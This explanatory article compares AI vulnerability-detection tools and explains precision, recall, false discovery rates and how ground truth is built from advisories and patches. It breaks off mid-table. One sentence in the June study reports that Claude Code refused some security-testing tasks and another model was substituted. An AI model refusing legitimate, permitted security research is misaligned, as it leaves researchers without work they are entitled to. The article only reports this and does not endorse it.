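# How to compare AI vulnerability-detection tools fairly: ground truth, precision, recall and token cost

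## What kinds of tools are compared, and what is measured?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private files or take over a server. Vulnerability-detection tools search source code for such mistakes and report the places that look dangerous. Some apply rules written by experts. Others use large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and code. To compare tools, researchers run them on the same code, in which people have already confirmed some vulnerabilities. They then count how many of these each tool finds, how many it misses and how many false alarms it raises.

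Vulnerability-detection tools have to find flaws like one in the database server MariaDB. Its mbstream utility unpacks backup archives into a folder. According to the record carried by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, mbstream did not check for file names containing "/../". In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above this one". Normal backups never contain such paths, but an attacker could build an archive that used them to make mbstream create files outside the target folder. MariaDB's developers fixed the flaw in five new releases.

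This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-44171. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each identifier refers to one specific vulnerability. An advisory is a public notice that describes a confirmed flaw. GitHub, the code-hosting company, keeps a large database of advisories, and a typical entry gives a description, a severity, the affected versions and the patched versions. The version information makes advisories useful for testing tools, because a researcher can fetch an affected version, run a tool on it and see whether the tool reports the flaw.

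Types of weakness have numbers too, listed in a catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *CWE-22* covers path traversal, in which a program builds a file path from outside input and fails to stop that path from leading out of the intended folder. A CVE number identifies a single flaw in a particular product, but thousands of such flaws can share a CWE number. CIRCL's site lists 14,386 vulnerabilities under CWE-22.

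### How the tools search a repository

A repository contains all of a project's files, often thousands of them. No tool can examine every line equally closely, so much of the difference between tools is in how they select the code to focus on.

Static analysers check code against written rules without running it. CodeQL turns the source code into something like a database and runs queries over it. For path traversal, a query might check whether text from outside the program can reach a call that opens a file. Security engineers call the entry point for outside data a source and the dangerous operation a sink. Semgrep is lighter and matches patterns in the structure of the code. The Clang Static Analyzer tracks a program's state along possible execution paths in C and C++ code. SpotBugs looks for known bug patterns in compiled Java.

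All of these depend on what the rule-writers anticipated. Large projects often wrap basic operations in their own functions. For example, a project may allocate memory through a private function that no general rule covers. An analyser that recognises only the standard functions will then miss even an obvious leak.

Specialised detectors put a language model inside a fixed analysis procedure, partly to get round this problem. IRIS, a detector for Java, has a model label a project's functions as possible sources and sinks, feeds the labels into CodeQL queries, and then has the model review the paths that the queries flag. KNighter has a model read the change that fixed an old bug and use it to write a new rule for the Clang Static Analyzer. In both tools, the model does limited, predefined tasks and ordinary program analysis does the rest.

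Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the work differently in *REVELIO*. Their detector, Revelio, looks only for memory-safety flaws in C and C++, where a program reads or writes memory it should not. In the first stage, a cheap model goes over the source files one by one, several times each, and lists possible flaws. Revelio then drops duplicates and implausible candidates and ranks the rest. In the second stage, a stronger model takes the top candidates and tries to construct an input that triggers each one. Revelio runs the program on that input with a sanitiser, a tool that detects illegal memory access while the program runs. It reports a vulnerability only if the sanitiser raises an error and the error recurs on an independent second run.

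One of the vulnerabilities Revelio found, CVE-2026-42216, was in OpenEXR, a library for image files. OpenEXR stores a list of strings in shortened form, in which each entry begins with the number of characters it shares with the previous entry. That number takes up one byte, or two if the previous entry is longer than 255 bytes. The code read these bytes without checking that the current entry contained them, so it read past the end of an entry that was too short. The bug had remained in the code for ten years despite long-running fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with masses of generated inputs. Random changes to a file rarely trigger the bug, because the file has to pass a series of earlier checks and then contain a long entry followed by a very short one. Revelio's model worked out these conditions from the code and built a file that met them.

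Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose products with no built-in procedure for security work. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo et al., 2026) describes agents as working in a loop. The agent observes the current state, chooses an action, carries it out and reasons over the result before choosing the next. To find vulnerabilities, it opens a file, searches the repository for functions that allocate memory or open files, reads the code around the matches and follows up whatever seems suspicious, much as a programmer would in an unfamiliar project.

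The approach is flexible, but an agent can search the right file and still miss the bug. In one case from the Linux kernel, a function reserved memory through the kernel-specific function nlmsg_new and then returned early without releasing it. Codex and Claude Code both searched the file, which ran to more than 17,000 lines, but neither identified nlmsg_new as a function that reserves memory, and both missed the leak.

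Specialised detectors and coding agents overlap. Revelio, for example, is a specialised detector, but its second stage is a small agent that can run commands and retry. Nie and colleagues, who reviewed 100 papers on security agents, found that researchers use the word "agent" inconsistently, for anything from a single model with tools to a team of models with planners and critics. Here, a tool counts as a specialised detector if the surrounding software, or harness, fixes the order of work, and as a coding agent if the model mostly chooses the next step itself.

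Both groups use tokens, the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and write. Providers charge by the token, usually more for those the model writes. Searching a repository takes many tokens. Revelio's median scan of a whole project read 14.6 million.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose people have already confirmed ten vulnerabilities in a project. A tool scans the project and files twenty reports. Six reports each identify a different one of the ten vulnerabilities, and the other fourteen describe safe code.

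The six are true positives, and the fourteen are false positives. The four listed vulnerabilities that no report identified are false negatives. From these counts come the measures that nearly every comparison uses:

- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 6/10 = 60%
- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 6/20 = 30%
- False discovery rate = false positives / (true positives + false positives) = 14/20 = 70%

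Recall measures how much a tool finds, and precision measures how far a developer can trust its reports. The false discovery rate is one minus precision. Neither recall nor precision means much alone. A tool that flagged every line of a project would reach 100% recall but be useless. In a project with ten flaws, a tool that filed a single correct report would have perfect precision but miss the other nine. Some papers combine recall and precision in a single number, the F-score.

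In real software, precision is easier to measure than recall. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which graded published claims about AI vulnerability research, used precision as its measure of correctness because someone can check every result a system delivers, but nobody knows which vulnerabilities it missed. Most comparisons therefore report known-vulnerability recall, the share of a prepared list of vulnerabilities that a tool finds. The list also affects precision, because a report that matches nothing on it may still describe a real, previously unknown flaw. The example above avoided this problem by assuming that the fourteen reports were wrong.

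"False-positive rate" is the most confusing term because it is used in two ways. In statistics, it means the share of harmless items that a test wrongly flags. If the example project has 1,000 safe functions, and each of the fourteen false alarms falls on a different one, the rate is 14/1,000, or 1.4%. Many security papers instead use the term for the share of reports that are wrong, which is 70% for the same tool. Hou and colleagues, for example, define "FP Rate" as the fraction of invalid reports among all the vulnerabilities that a tool claims. Readers should check the denominator before comparing false-positive rates.

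### Two studies with different winners

Two comparisons from 2026 show how widely published results can differ. In the larger one, released in January and later revised, researchers ran eleven tools on 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. The tools were five specialised detectors, two coding agents and four static analysers. The C and C++ cases are all memory errors: leaks, uses of memory after its release, and null-pointer dereferences, in which a program tries to use a pointer that points to nothing. The Java cases cover path traversal, three kinds of injection, and resources that a program opens and never closes.

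The researchers tested each tool only on the weakness types it supports, so the test set was not the same for every tool. INFERROI, for example, detects only unclosed resources. The researchers ran the specialised detectors both with their original models and with the newer GPT-5.4. Codex also ran on GPT-5.4, and Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A vulnerability counted as found if a tool reported the vulnerable point in the code. The counts below use the GPT-5.4 versions of the specialised detectors.

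| Tool | Kind | C/C++ found | Java found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 |
| Codex | Coding agent | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 |
| INFERROI | Specialised detector | – | 33 of 50 |
| IRIS | Specialised detector | – | 33 of 105 |
| LLMDFA | Specialised detector | – | 1 of 39 |
| RepoAudit | Specialised detector | 2 of 110 | – |
| KNighter | Specialised detector | 0 of 110 | – |
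| CodeQL | Static analyser | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 |
| SpotBugs | Static analyser | – | 23 of 155 |
| Semgrep | Static analyser | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Static analyser | 0 of 110 | – |

The coding agents generally find far more flaws than the specialised detectors. On C and C++, the agents average 59.55% recall, with nearly identical scores. On Java, Claude Code reaches 81.94% and Codex 63.87%. Codex and RepoAudit both ran on GPT-5.4 and searched for the same 110 flaws, but Codex found 66 and RepoAudit found two, so the model alone cannot explain the gap. INFERROI is the only specialised detector that comes close to an agent. It found 33 of its 50 cases of unclosed resources, while Codex found 39 and Claude Code found 45.

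The researchers ran each configuration once, and language models' answers vary between runs. A second run could easily reorder Codex and Claude Code on C and C++, where they differ by one vulnerability, but it would not close the gap between 66 and two.

The same researchers also ran the tools on current versions of 24 actively maintained projects and modules. They couldn't measure recall without a list of the flaws in this code, so they sampled the tools' reports and estimated the share that were wrong, called the false discovery rate. Codex produced 44 reports in total, with a false discovery rate of 9% on C and C++ and 32% on Java. Claude Code produced 131, with rates of 74% and 82%. The rates for the specialised detectors using GPT-5.4 ranged from 79% to 100%. By this measure, Claude Code is hardly better than a static analyser, and on Java it does slightly worse than CodeQL, whose rate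 was 77%. The researchers used Codex to classify the reports, including its own, as real flaws or false alarms. They checked 621 of these classifications by hand and found 94% of them correct.

Hou and colleagues reached a very different ranking in June 2026, when they compared Revelio with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Sorcar. They drew 100 C and C++ projects at random from the memory-safety cases in CyberGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in open-source software. Each project had one known vulnerability. The team couldn't afford to scan all 100 projects in full, so in each project they pointed every tool at the source file that contained the known vulnerability, without describing the vulnerability.

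They also required stronger proof, counting a vulnerability only if the tool supplied an input that triggered a sanitiser when the team reran it. The team prompted the coding agents to list every possible memory-safety violation and confirm each with such an input. Revelio used Claude Haiku 4.5 for its first stage and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its second. The three other tools used more expensive models. Codex used GPT-5.5 and the other two used Claude Opus 4.7, with Opus 4.6 replacing it where Claude Code refused a task.

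| Tool | Known vulnerabilities found (of 100) | All confirmed vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities claimed | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 69 | 175 | 175 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 53 | 55 | 107 | 49% |
| Codex | 39 | 39 | 97 | 60% |
| Sorcar | 31 | 31 | 43 | 28% |

Revelio has the highest recall, and its lead is larger in the second column. Besides the 69 known vulnerabilities, it confirmed 106 others in the same files, while Claude Code confirmed two others and Codex and Sorcar none. Revelio's false discovery rate of zero needs a more careful reading because it follows from the design. Revelio reports a vulnerability only after a sanitiser has raised an error, so its reports can hardly fail a sanitiser check. The coding agents had instructions to confirm their findings, but their software didn't enforce this.

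Hou and colleagues repeated the test on ten vulnerabilities that became public after every model involved had been released, to rule out memorised answers. Revelio found nine, Claude Code seven, Codex six and Sorcar two. The tools ranked in the same order as before, but ten cases are too few to measure the gaps between them with any confidence.

Claude Code found 59% of the known C and C++ vulnerabilities in the January study and 53% in the June study. Despite these similar results, it was far ahead of every specialised detector tested in January but 16 percentage points behind one in June. A security team that read only one of the studies would therefore choose a coding agent if it read January's and a specialised detector if it read June's.

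## How does a list of known advisories become ground truth?

The January and June studies both scored tools against vulnerabilities that people had already confirmed. A list of such vulnerabilities, together with the code that contains each one, is the ground truth of a comparison. Most lists start from advisories, which exist mainly so that users know which versions to replace. A researcher who wants to test a tool must also work out which version to scan, which change fixed the flaw, which lines cause it, and whether it is really there. Each step drops some advisories and introduces some errors.

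*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an advisory for Open WebUI, a web interface for chatting with language models, to show how a flaw can run through several parts of a program. When a certain setting is on, Open WebUI passes the text of a stored prompt through several components and finally assigns it to innerHTML, which makes the browser treat the text as part of the page's code. This weakness, called stored cross-site scripting, lets an attacker hide a script in a prompt, and the script then runs in the browser of whoever inserts the prompt.

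### From the advisory to the code

Open WebUI's repository is easy to find because its code is on GitHub. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) tried to find the repository for each of the 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. They used the advisory's source-code field or, failing that, its links to commits (saved sets of changes). For 4,431 advisories, about one in eight, neither led to a repository on GitHub. Another 117 dropped out because their repositories were no longer public.

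The next step is to choose a version. Advisories usually give a range of affected versions, such as every release before a certain number, but a tool needs one specific copy of the code. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) submits each version of a software component to OSV, a public vulnerability database, which returns the vulnerabilities whose ranges include that version.

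The affected-version ranges in advisories are often wrong. CVE records usually name only the version with the fix, so the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) tends to mark every earlier version as vulnerable, according to *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026). The flaw may have entered the code only a few releases before the fix. If a researcher tests a tool on a release that predates the flaw, the tool is counted as missing a flaw that isn't there. Reliable version data takes a lot of work to produce. Manually curating the 1,128 vulnerabilities in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) took a month and a half.

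Using the commit just before the fix avoids most of this trouble, because the developers evidently still had a flaw to fix. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for all 500 tasks in VLoc Bench, which come from 290 repositories. Each task has one snapshot from immediately before the fix and one from after it.

An advisory can become ground truth only if someone can identify the fix. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, downloaded all 404,454 CVE records and followed the links tagged as patches. Only 30,773 records, or 7.6%, linked to a commit on GitHub or the Linux kernel's own site. One fix can also appear as several commits, for instance when developers copy it into older releases. Ouchebara and Dupont removed such copies where they could and dropped any CVE that still had more than one commit.

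Some older datasets found repairs by searching commits for security-related words, which is less reliable. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) examined one of them, D2A, and found that most of the commits its search had flagged did not fix a vulnerability, because the search matched words without accounting for their context.

### Entry points, critical operations and traces

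Once the version is settled, the researcher has to mark the flaw in the code, which VulnGym does in unusual detail. Ji and colleagues began with 3,632 GitHub-reviewed, high-severity advisories published between January 2025 and April 2026, covering 1,579 repositories. They kept only advisories from November 2025 onwards, to reduce the chance that models had seen the answers in training. They also kept only repositories with more than 10,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow, and dropped advisories whose repository or vulnerable version they couldn't establish. That left 184 advisories in 23 repositories.

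For each advisory, they recorded three things:

- The entry point is a place that an outsider can reach and use to trigger the flaw, such as the function that handles a web request.
- The critical operation is the place where the flaw takes effect. It can be an unsafe action or a spot where a security check is missing.
- The trace is the ordered list of code locations that leads from the entry point to the critical operation.

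In Open WebUI, the critical operation is the assignment to innerHTML, and the trace goes back from there through the components that carried the prompt text. Entry points and critical operations are similar to a static analyser's sources and sinks, except that a missing check also counts as a critical operation.

A flaw can have several entry points. If two web requests reach the same unsafe line by independent paths, VulnGym stores two entries, which is how 184 advisories became 408 entries. Ji and colleagues report recall by entry, which gives an advisory with ten entries ten times the weight of an advisory with one, and recall by advisory, which weights them equally.

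Ji and colleagues then compared every location in the pipeline's draft records with the source code line by line, to catch shifted line numbers and missing files. Two reviewers independently judged whether each entry was correct, needed repair, was wrong or could not be settled. A third, more senior reviewer decided the disputed and unsettled cases. Entries that needed repair went back for correction and another review, and the team discarded those they couldn't tie to reliable files and lines.

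The two reviewers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would make the reviewers agree on 60% of entries, for example, a kappa of 0.87 would mean they agreed on about 95%. That is high, but the reviewers were judging paths that the pipeline had already proposed, so their agreement can't show that the pipeline found every valid path. A tool that reports a valid path missing from the list gets no credit for it.

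### Why patched lines are a poor label

A method that takes much less work is to take the lines that the fix changed and label them as the vulnerability. Most large datasets have done this in some form, since a computer can compare the code before and after the fix without human judgement. But a patch shows where the developers chose to stop the problem, which may be some distance from its cause.

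*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works through a null-pointer flaw in a function called nntp_fetch_headers. The function calls a helper in another file to reserve memory for a list of messages, and the helper returns a null pointer if the requested size is zero. The calling function never checks for this and uses the pointer in two places, either of which can crash the program. The fix adds two lines to nntp_fetch_headers that stop it if the pointer is null.

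Those two lines are useless as a label because they don't exist in the vulnerable version. Marking the whole function that contains them is better but leaves out the helper, and without the helper a reader can't tell that the pointer might be null. Adding every caller and callee of nntp_fetch_headers would bring in 67 functions, nearly all irrelevant.

Sun and colleagues instead describe each flaw by a root-cause chain, which lists the statements needed to explain the flaw and the conditions that must hold for it to occur. In the example, the helper must return a null pointer, the first function must store it, and one of two later lines must use it. One chain therefore covers both ways of triggering the flaw.

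A language model builds the chains by starting from the patched statements and repeatedly querying Joern, a program-analysis tool, until it has enough code to explain the flaw. Sun and colleagues did this for 1,000 C and C++ vulnerabilities and compared the chains with the code that each patch had touched. For 59.7% of the vulnerabilities, the chain included code that the patch had not touched. The share of vulnerabilities involving more than one function was 40.8% judging by the patches and 70.3% judging by the chains.

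The additional code helped detectors. In the cases where the chain added code, four language models gained between 7.5 and 13 percentage points in F1 when they received the chain's context instead of the patch's. F1 is the F-score that weighs precision and recall equally:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The chains also contain errors. In a manual check of 100 chains, the conditions were correct in 98, but the chains included on average only 87.8% of the statements that people considered essential. Sun and colleagues also had three models extract chains for 93 vulnerabilities. The models described the same cause in about 95% of cases, but their lists of essential statements overlapped much less, with F1 scores between 68% and 74%. Competent analysts can apparently agree on what is wrong while pointing to different lines, so even a good label shouldn't be the only accepted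 answer.

Many fixes only add code, like the null check above. Ouchebara and Dupont found such fixes in 5,194 of 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions (32.6%). The share is 39.6% for null-pointer flaws and 42.3% for memory leaks, where the usual fix is to add the missing release. In 4,248 of the 5,194, a line-by-line comparison marks nothing in the old version. In the other 946, it marks the wrong lines, for instance because the fix indented them. Some datasets silently drop such cases, which removes many of the most common C and C++ flaws from the test.

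Ouchebara and Dupont's dataset, VulSpot, links the code a fix adds to an existing statement that uses the same variable. When the fix adds a null check, that statement is usually the line that used the unchecked pointer. The method finds a location for 99.3% of the functions that would otherwise have none, but some links are based only on a shared name or the position of the new code. Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet audited the linking rules by hand.

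Patched code can still be a reasonable target when the question is what a defender must change. Priyanshu and colleagues treat the source files modified by the fix as the correct answer, arguing that a security engineer must investigate and repair these files. Anyone can derive the same label from the fix. But in the null-pointer example, a tool that named only the helper's file would score zero, even though the null pointer comes from there.

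### What wrong labels did to older datasets

Before coding agents, most research treated detection as a yes-or-no question about a single function. To get enough examples, researchers collected commits that fixed vulnerabilities and labelled as vulnerable every function those commits changed. But developers often tidy up, rename things or adjust neighbouring functions in the same commit, and those functions got the label too.

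Estimates of a dataset's label accuracy can depend heavily on the auditor. An audit for *DiverseVul* (2023) found that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, a widely used C and C++ dataset, were vulnerable. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) quotes a different audit, by Croft and colleagues, that found 45.7% of BigVul's labels wrong, which would leave 54.3% correct. The gap is wider for another dataset, Devign. Croft and colleagues found at least 20% of its labels wrong, while in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), Ding, Fu and colleagues judged only 24% of its vulnerable labels right. Ding and colleagues required the function itself to contain the vulnerability, so they did not count functions that developers had changed merely to fit in with the fix.

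Ding and colleagues then built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, using two rules. They labelled a function as vulnerable if it was the only one that a security commit had changed, or if the CVE's description named either the function or a file in which only that function had changed. In their manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. However, the rules excluded many real vulnerabilities, especially those whose fixes changed several functions.

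Ding and colleagues trained and tested StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter language model for code, on BigVul, where it reached an F1 of 68.26%. The same trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul raised that to 18.05%, so part of the drop came from testing the model on a dataset it had not been trained on.

Better labels don't account for all of the remaining gap either. Exact copies of functions from the training set made up 12.7% of BigVul's test set, while PrimeVul has none. PrimeVul also tests models on later commits than those they trained on, and vulnerable functions are rarer in it, which makes high precision harder to reach. The two figures are now out of date, as *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) reports that a system called VulInstruct had reached 45% on PrimeVul by 2025. They are still useful as a warning that a high score can come largely from how people assembled the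 test.

Weakness types can be wrong as well. *R+R* (2025) found many wrong CWE numbers in a dataset for training repair tools. It also found cases where BigVul and a similar dataset, CVEfixes, listed different numbers for the same flaw because the official database had changed between the two collections. In a comparison like January's, which tested each tool only on the weakness types it supports, a wrong CWE number can lead to a tool being tested on a flaw it was never meant to find.

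### Present before the repair, absent after it

A good test case also needs a check that the flaw is in the code before the repair and gone afterwards. For memory errors, researchers can look for an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which is strong evidence that they have the right commits. Many other flaws don't cause crashes, such as one that makes a web service show one customer another's messages.

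*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tests how well language-model agents find the kinds of flaws that occur in Airbnb's own code, so it uses the company's internal tickets as ground truth instead of public advisories. The tickets came from outside researchers who report flaws for a reward, security firms hired to attack the company's systems, and Airbnb's engineers.

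Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri kept only tickets with a link to the pull request that fixed the flaw, and excluded those whose fix lay outside the application's code. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before it joins the main code. From the remaining tickets, they built two overlapping sets to answer different questions.

One set of 49 cases tests whether an agent can find a flaw already in the repository. The agent gets the code as it stood just before the repair. To check each case, a language model read the ticket and judged whether the flaw was detectable before the repair and whether it was detectable after. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri kept only the cases with a clear yes for the first and a clear no for the second. The check takes little effort and needs no working exploit, but it probably makes the set easier, because it removes flaws that a language model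 can't recognise even with the ticket, and agents are likely to miss those flaws.

The other set contains 40 cases and tests whether an agent would have kept the flaw out of the codebase. The agent reviews the pull request that introduced the flaw, much as Airbnb's live system reviews new code. Tickets don't record which pull request that was, so a language model compared the fix with the project's history and produced a ranked list of possible pull requests, which one of the two researchers then checked by hand.

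The need to trace each flaw to the pull request that introduced it limited the size of the set. Some flaws were older than the recorded pull requests, and others had come in with outside software. Some needed two changes, as when one pull request added dangerous code behind a switch and a later one turned the switch on. Neither change was enough on its own, so the researchers left such cases out. The 40 cases therefore favour flaws with a single, traceable origin, while the 49 can include flaws that built up over time. The models also ranked in a different order on the two sets, so results for reviewing new changes shouldn't be used to judge how well a model scans old code.

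The repaired version of a case, its fixed companion, can also show whether a tool still raises the alarm once the flaw is gone. But "fixed" applies only to the flaw in the advisory. *ReposVul* (2024) points out that patches sometimes introduce new vulnerabilities, and a fixed version may also contain old flaws that nobody has reported. An alarm about something else in a fixed companion is therefore not necessarily false.

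### Which flaws never reach the list

Even a perfectly labelled list contains only flaws that someone found, reported and repaired. The methods people used to find them also shape the list. Airbnb's engineers, for instance, relied partly on static analysis, so some of the flaws on their list are ones that static analysers can find. Airbnb's reports also contained far more authorisation flaws, which let users do things they have no permission to do, than other kinds. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri adjusted their sampling to balance this and acknowledge that the balance they chose was a matter of judgement.

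Public advisories contain almost nothing about code that companies keep private. Airbnb's flaws included misuse of internal libraries and gaps in its own access-control system. A tool could do well on every public list and still miss these flaws, because detecting them requires first working out the company's internal rules. Airbnb's 40 and 49 cases provide evidence about such flaws, but from only one company.

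GitHub's review process narrows the public record further. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that GitHub had reviewed just 23,563 of 288,604 advisories, or 8.2%, by August 2025. GitHub reviews only advisories for packages in the software collections it supports, such as Maven for Java and npm for JavaScript. None of the twelve collections in the study is dedicated to C or C++, so a benchmark drawn from reviewed advisories will provide little evidence of how well a tool works on a typical C program.

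A few projects can also dominate a list. The Linux kernel's developers have assigned their own CVE numbers since February 2024 and now issue thousands a year, so 75.1% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions in VulSpot come from the kernel. An average over the full dataset therefore mostly measures performance on Linux code. VulnGym has a milder version of this problem, with 184 advisories from 23 repositories, an average of eight each. Flaws in one project often share the same coding habits, so these advisories provide less independent evidence than they would if each came from a different repository.

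Researchers then add filters of their own, usually for practical reasons.

| Test set | Drawn from | Main filters | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnGym | 3,632 high-severity GitHub advisories | Recent; over 10,000 stars; vulnerable version identifiable | 184 advisories |
| VLoc Bench | GitHub advisories | Public repository; known weakness type; fix changes source code and at most 50 files | 500 tasks |
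| ChainVul | An older dataset of CVEs | On GitHub; under 200 MB; all linked pages still online | 1,000 vulnerabilities |
| CWE-Bench-Java | Java vulnerabilities | Project compiles | 120 vulnerabilities |
| Airbnb | Internal tickets | Repair in application code; clear before-and-after result or known origin | 49 and 40 cases |

Each filter changes which flaws a recall figure describes. For example, a list might contain 1,000 advisories, 100 of them in popular projects. A tool that finds 60 of those 100 and 270 of the other 900 has a recall of 33% on the full list, but 60% if the researchers keep only popular projects. A company with an obscure codebase should expect recall closer to the 30% that the tool achieved on the other 900.

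With real filters, the direction of the effect is harder to predict. Projects with many stars may have cleaner code and better documentation, which would help a tool, but they may also be larger. Priyanshu and colleagues examined about 40,000 results from 27 models to find which repository features correlated with success. Models did worse in larger repositories and better where a few big files held most of the code. All the features together explained less than a fifth of the variation, so they can't predict the result for a particular project.

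Severity had almost no influence in the same analysis. Keeping only severe flaws may therefore barely change how hard the test is, but it does change what the result covers. Of the advisories GitHub had reviewed by August 2025, 49% were high or critical, so this filter would discard about half. A team that must also handle medium-severity flaws would learn nothing about them directly.

Limiting the test to projects that compile makes it possible to include SpotBugs, which can only read compiled Java, and tools that need a working build because they confirm flaws by running the program. But it also excludes old or poorly maintained code that no longer builds. A coding agent can still read that code, so the filter removes the cases where the agent would have had an advantage.

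Researchers can show these effects by reporting recall for separate groups. VulSpot includes a test set that excludes the kernel and a balanced version that caps recent kernel CVEs at their earlier yearly average. The cap lowers the kernel's share of vulnerable C and C++ functions from 75.1% to 29.7%.

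## What may each tool be told, and what may it already know?

Once the test cases are ready, researchers decide what each tool receives along with the code. A tool pointed to the right file has an easier job than one that must search thousands. Reference information is anything a tool receives about the target beyond the code, from the type of weakness to the patch that fixed the flaw. A language model may also have information the researchers never gave it, because its training data included the advisory or because it can look the advisory up during the test.

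### From the code alone to nearly the whole answer

Both coding agents missed a leak in a Linux kernel function that allocated memory with nlmsg_new. This example shows how much each kind of reference reveals.

| Reference information | In the case of the kernel leak | What the tool no longer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| None | The kernel's source code | – |
| Weakness type | "Look for memory leaks" | What kind of mistake to look for |
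| File name | The name of the 17,000-line file | Where in the repository to look |
| List of dangerous functions | nlmsg_new reserves memory | What the project's own functions do |
| Example patches | Fixes for other leaks | What such a mistake and its repair look like |
| Advisory text | A description of this leak | What is wrong, and often roughly where |
| The patch | The lines that fixed this leak | Nearly everything |

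The order is only approximate in the middle. Naming the file almost reveals the flaw if the file is short, but if it has 17,000 lines, the tool still has most of the work of finding it. A list of functions covers the whole project but doesn't point to any particular flaw.

CyberGym, the benchmark behind the June comparison, has several levels that differ in how much the agent is told. According to Hou and colleagues, an agent receives no description of the vulnerability at Level 0 and a written one at Level 1. Their own test falls between these levels because they told every tool which file was vulnerable but gave no description, patch or crash report. In the prompt for the coding agents, they also gave the type of weakness, memory safety.

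Hou and colleagues argue that a tool will find the known vulnerability under this protocol if and only if it would have found it in a full scan. This is plausible for Revelio's first stage, which goes through the files one by one anyway, but less certain for the second. In this test, Revelio tried to confirm only its five highest-ranked candidates, all from the named file. In a full scan, candidates from other files could take some of those five places unless the limit grew with the project. The limit affects recall, which in a trial on ten projects was 60% when Revelio could pursue one candidate and 90% when it could pursue five.

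A coding agent, by contrast, normally chooses which files to open, and in a large project it may never open the vulnerable one. Naming the file removes that risk, so it may have helped the agents more than it helped Revelio. Hou and colleagues scanned seven whole projects, but only with Revelio, so the size of its lead over the agents in a full scan is unknown.

*BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, deliberately varies how much information an agent receives. The benchmark covers 25 open-source systems and 40 flaws for which bug bounty programmes had paid $10 to $30,485. Its tasks range from finding an unknown flaw to exploiting a specific one, with graded hints in between. One flaw, in the AI developer platform Lunary, let any user delete another user's project. To detect it, an agent receives the code, access to a running server and the logins of two users. To exploit it, the agent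 also receives details of the flaw, the identifier of the project to delete and a program that checks whether the deletion worked.

Even the detection task in BountyBench can include a mild hint. Showing that one user can delete another's project requires two accounts, so supplying two logins hints at the flaw. Even a full description of a flaw doesn't guarantee that a tool can exploit it. Codex exploited 32.5% of the flaws described to it, and Claude Code exploited 57.5%.

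VulnGym's main task is near the top of the scale because the agent receives the advisory's title and description and the vulnerable code. It must report the entry point, the critical operation and the trace between them. In three other tasks, Ji and colleagues give the agent the entry point, the critical operation or both, and ask for the missing part.

Despite the description, scores on the main task are low. Ji and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and agent software on the 31 advisories with the longest traces. The best, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash running in the agent OpenHands, found seven, or 22.6%. One reason is that a hit requires both the entry point and the critical operation to be within five lines of the recorded locations. These scores measure how well an agent locates a flaw described to it, so they can't be compared with Claude Code's 59% on C and C++ in the January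 study, where the tools had no descriptions.

In *QLCoder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) let their language model consult nearly all the information about a vulnerability that is already public, including the CVE description and the patch. The model writes a CodeQL query for the vulnerability, and a checker runs the query on both the vulnerable and the repaired version and reports what went wrong. The model gets up to ten attempts. On 130 CVEs, QLCoder's queries found 80%, while IRIS found 35.4% and CodeQL's standard queries found 20%.

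Neither IRIS nor CodeQL saw the patch, so that comparison is easy to misread. The 80% shows that QLCoder can usually turn a known flaw into a working query. Such queries can be used to check that a flaw hasn't come back or to find copies of it elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues used one to find two unknown bugs in other repositories. But the 80% is not evidence that QLCoder would beat IRIS on a project whose flaws nobody has described. A closer comparison is with Claude Code, which had the same checker but not QLCoder's tools for looking up documentation and examples. On 20 CVEs, Claude Code reached 55% recall and QLCoder reached 80%. That is a lead of 25 percentage points for QLCoder, compared with 45 over IRIS and 60 over CodeQL on the larger set.

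### What a complete function list is worth

The January comparison, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), includes the best controlled test of reference information. The researchers found two main reasons why the tools missed C and C++ flaws. Either the tool lacked information about what one of the project's own functions did, or it had that information but never examined the relevant call. Together, these explained 40 of Codex's 44 misses, 40 of Claude Code's 45 and all 108 of RepoAudit's.

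Li and colleagues therefore retested four tools on the 50 memory leaks in their test set. The only change was that they gave the tools the project-specific functions that allocate and release memory.

| Tool | Found without the list | Found with the list | Gain in recall | Share of earlier misses removed |
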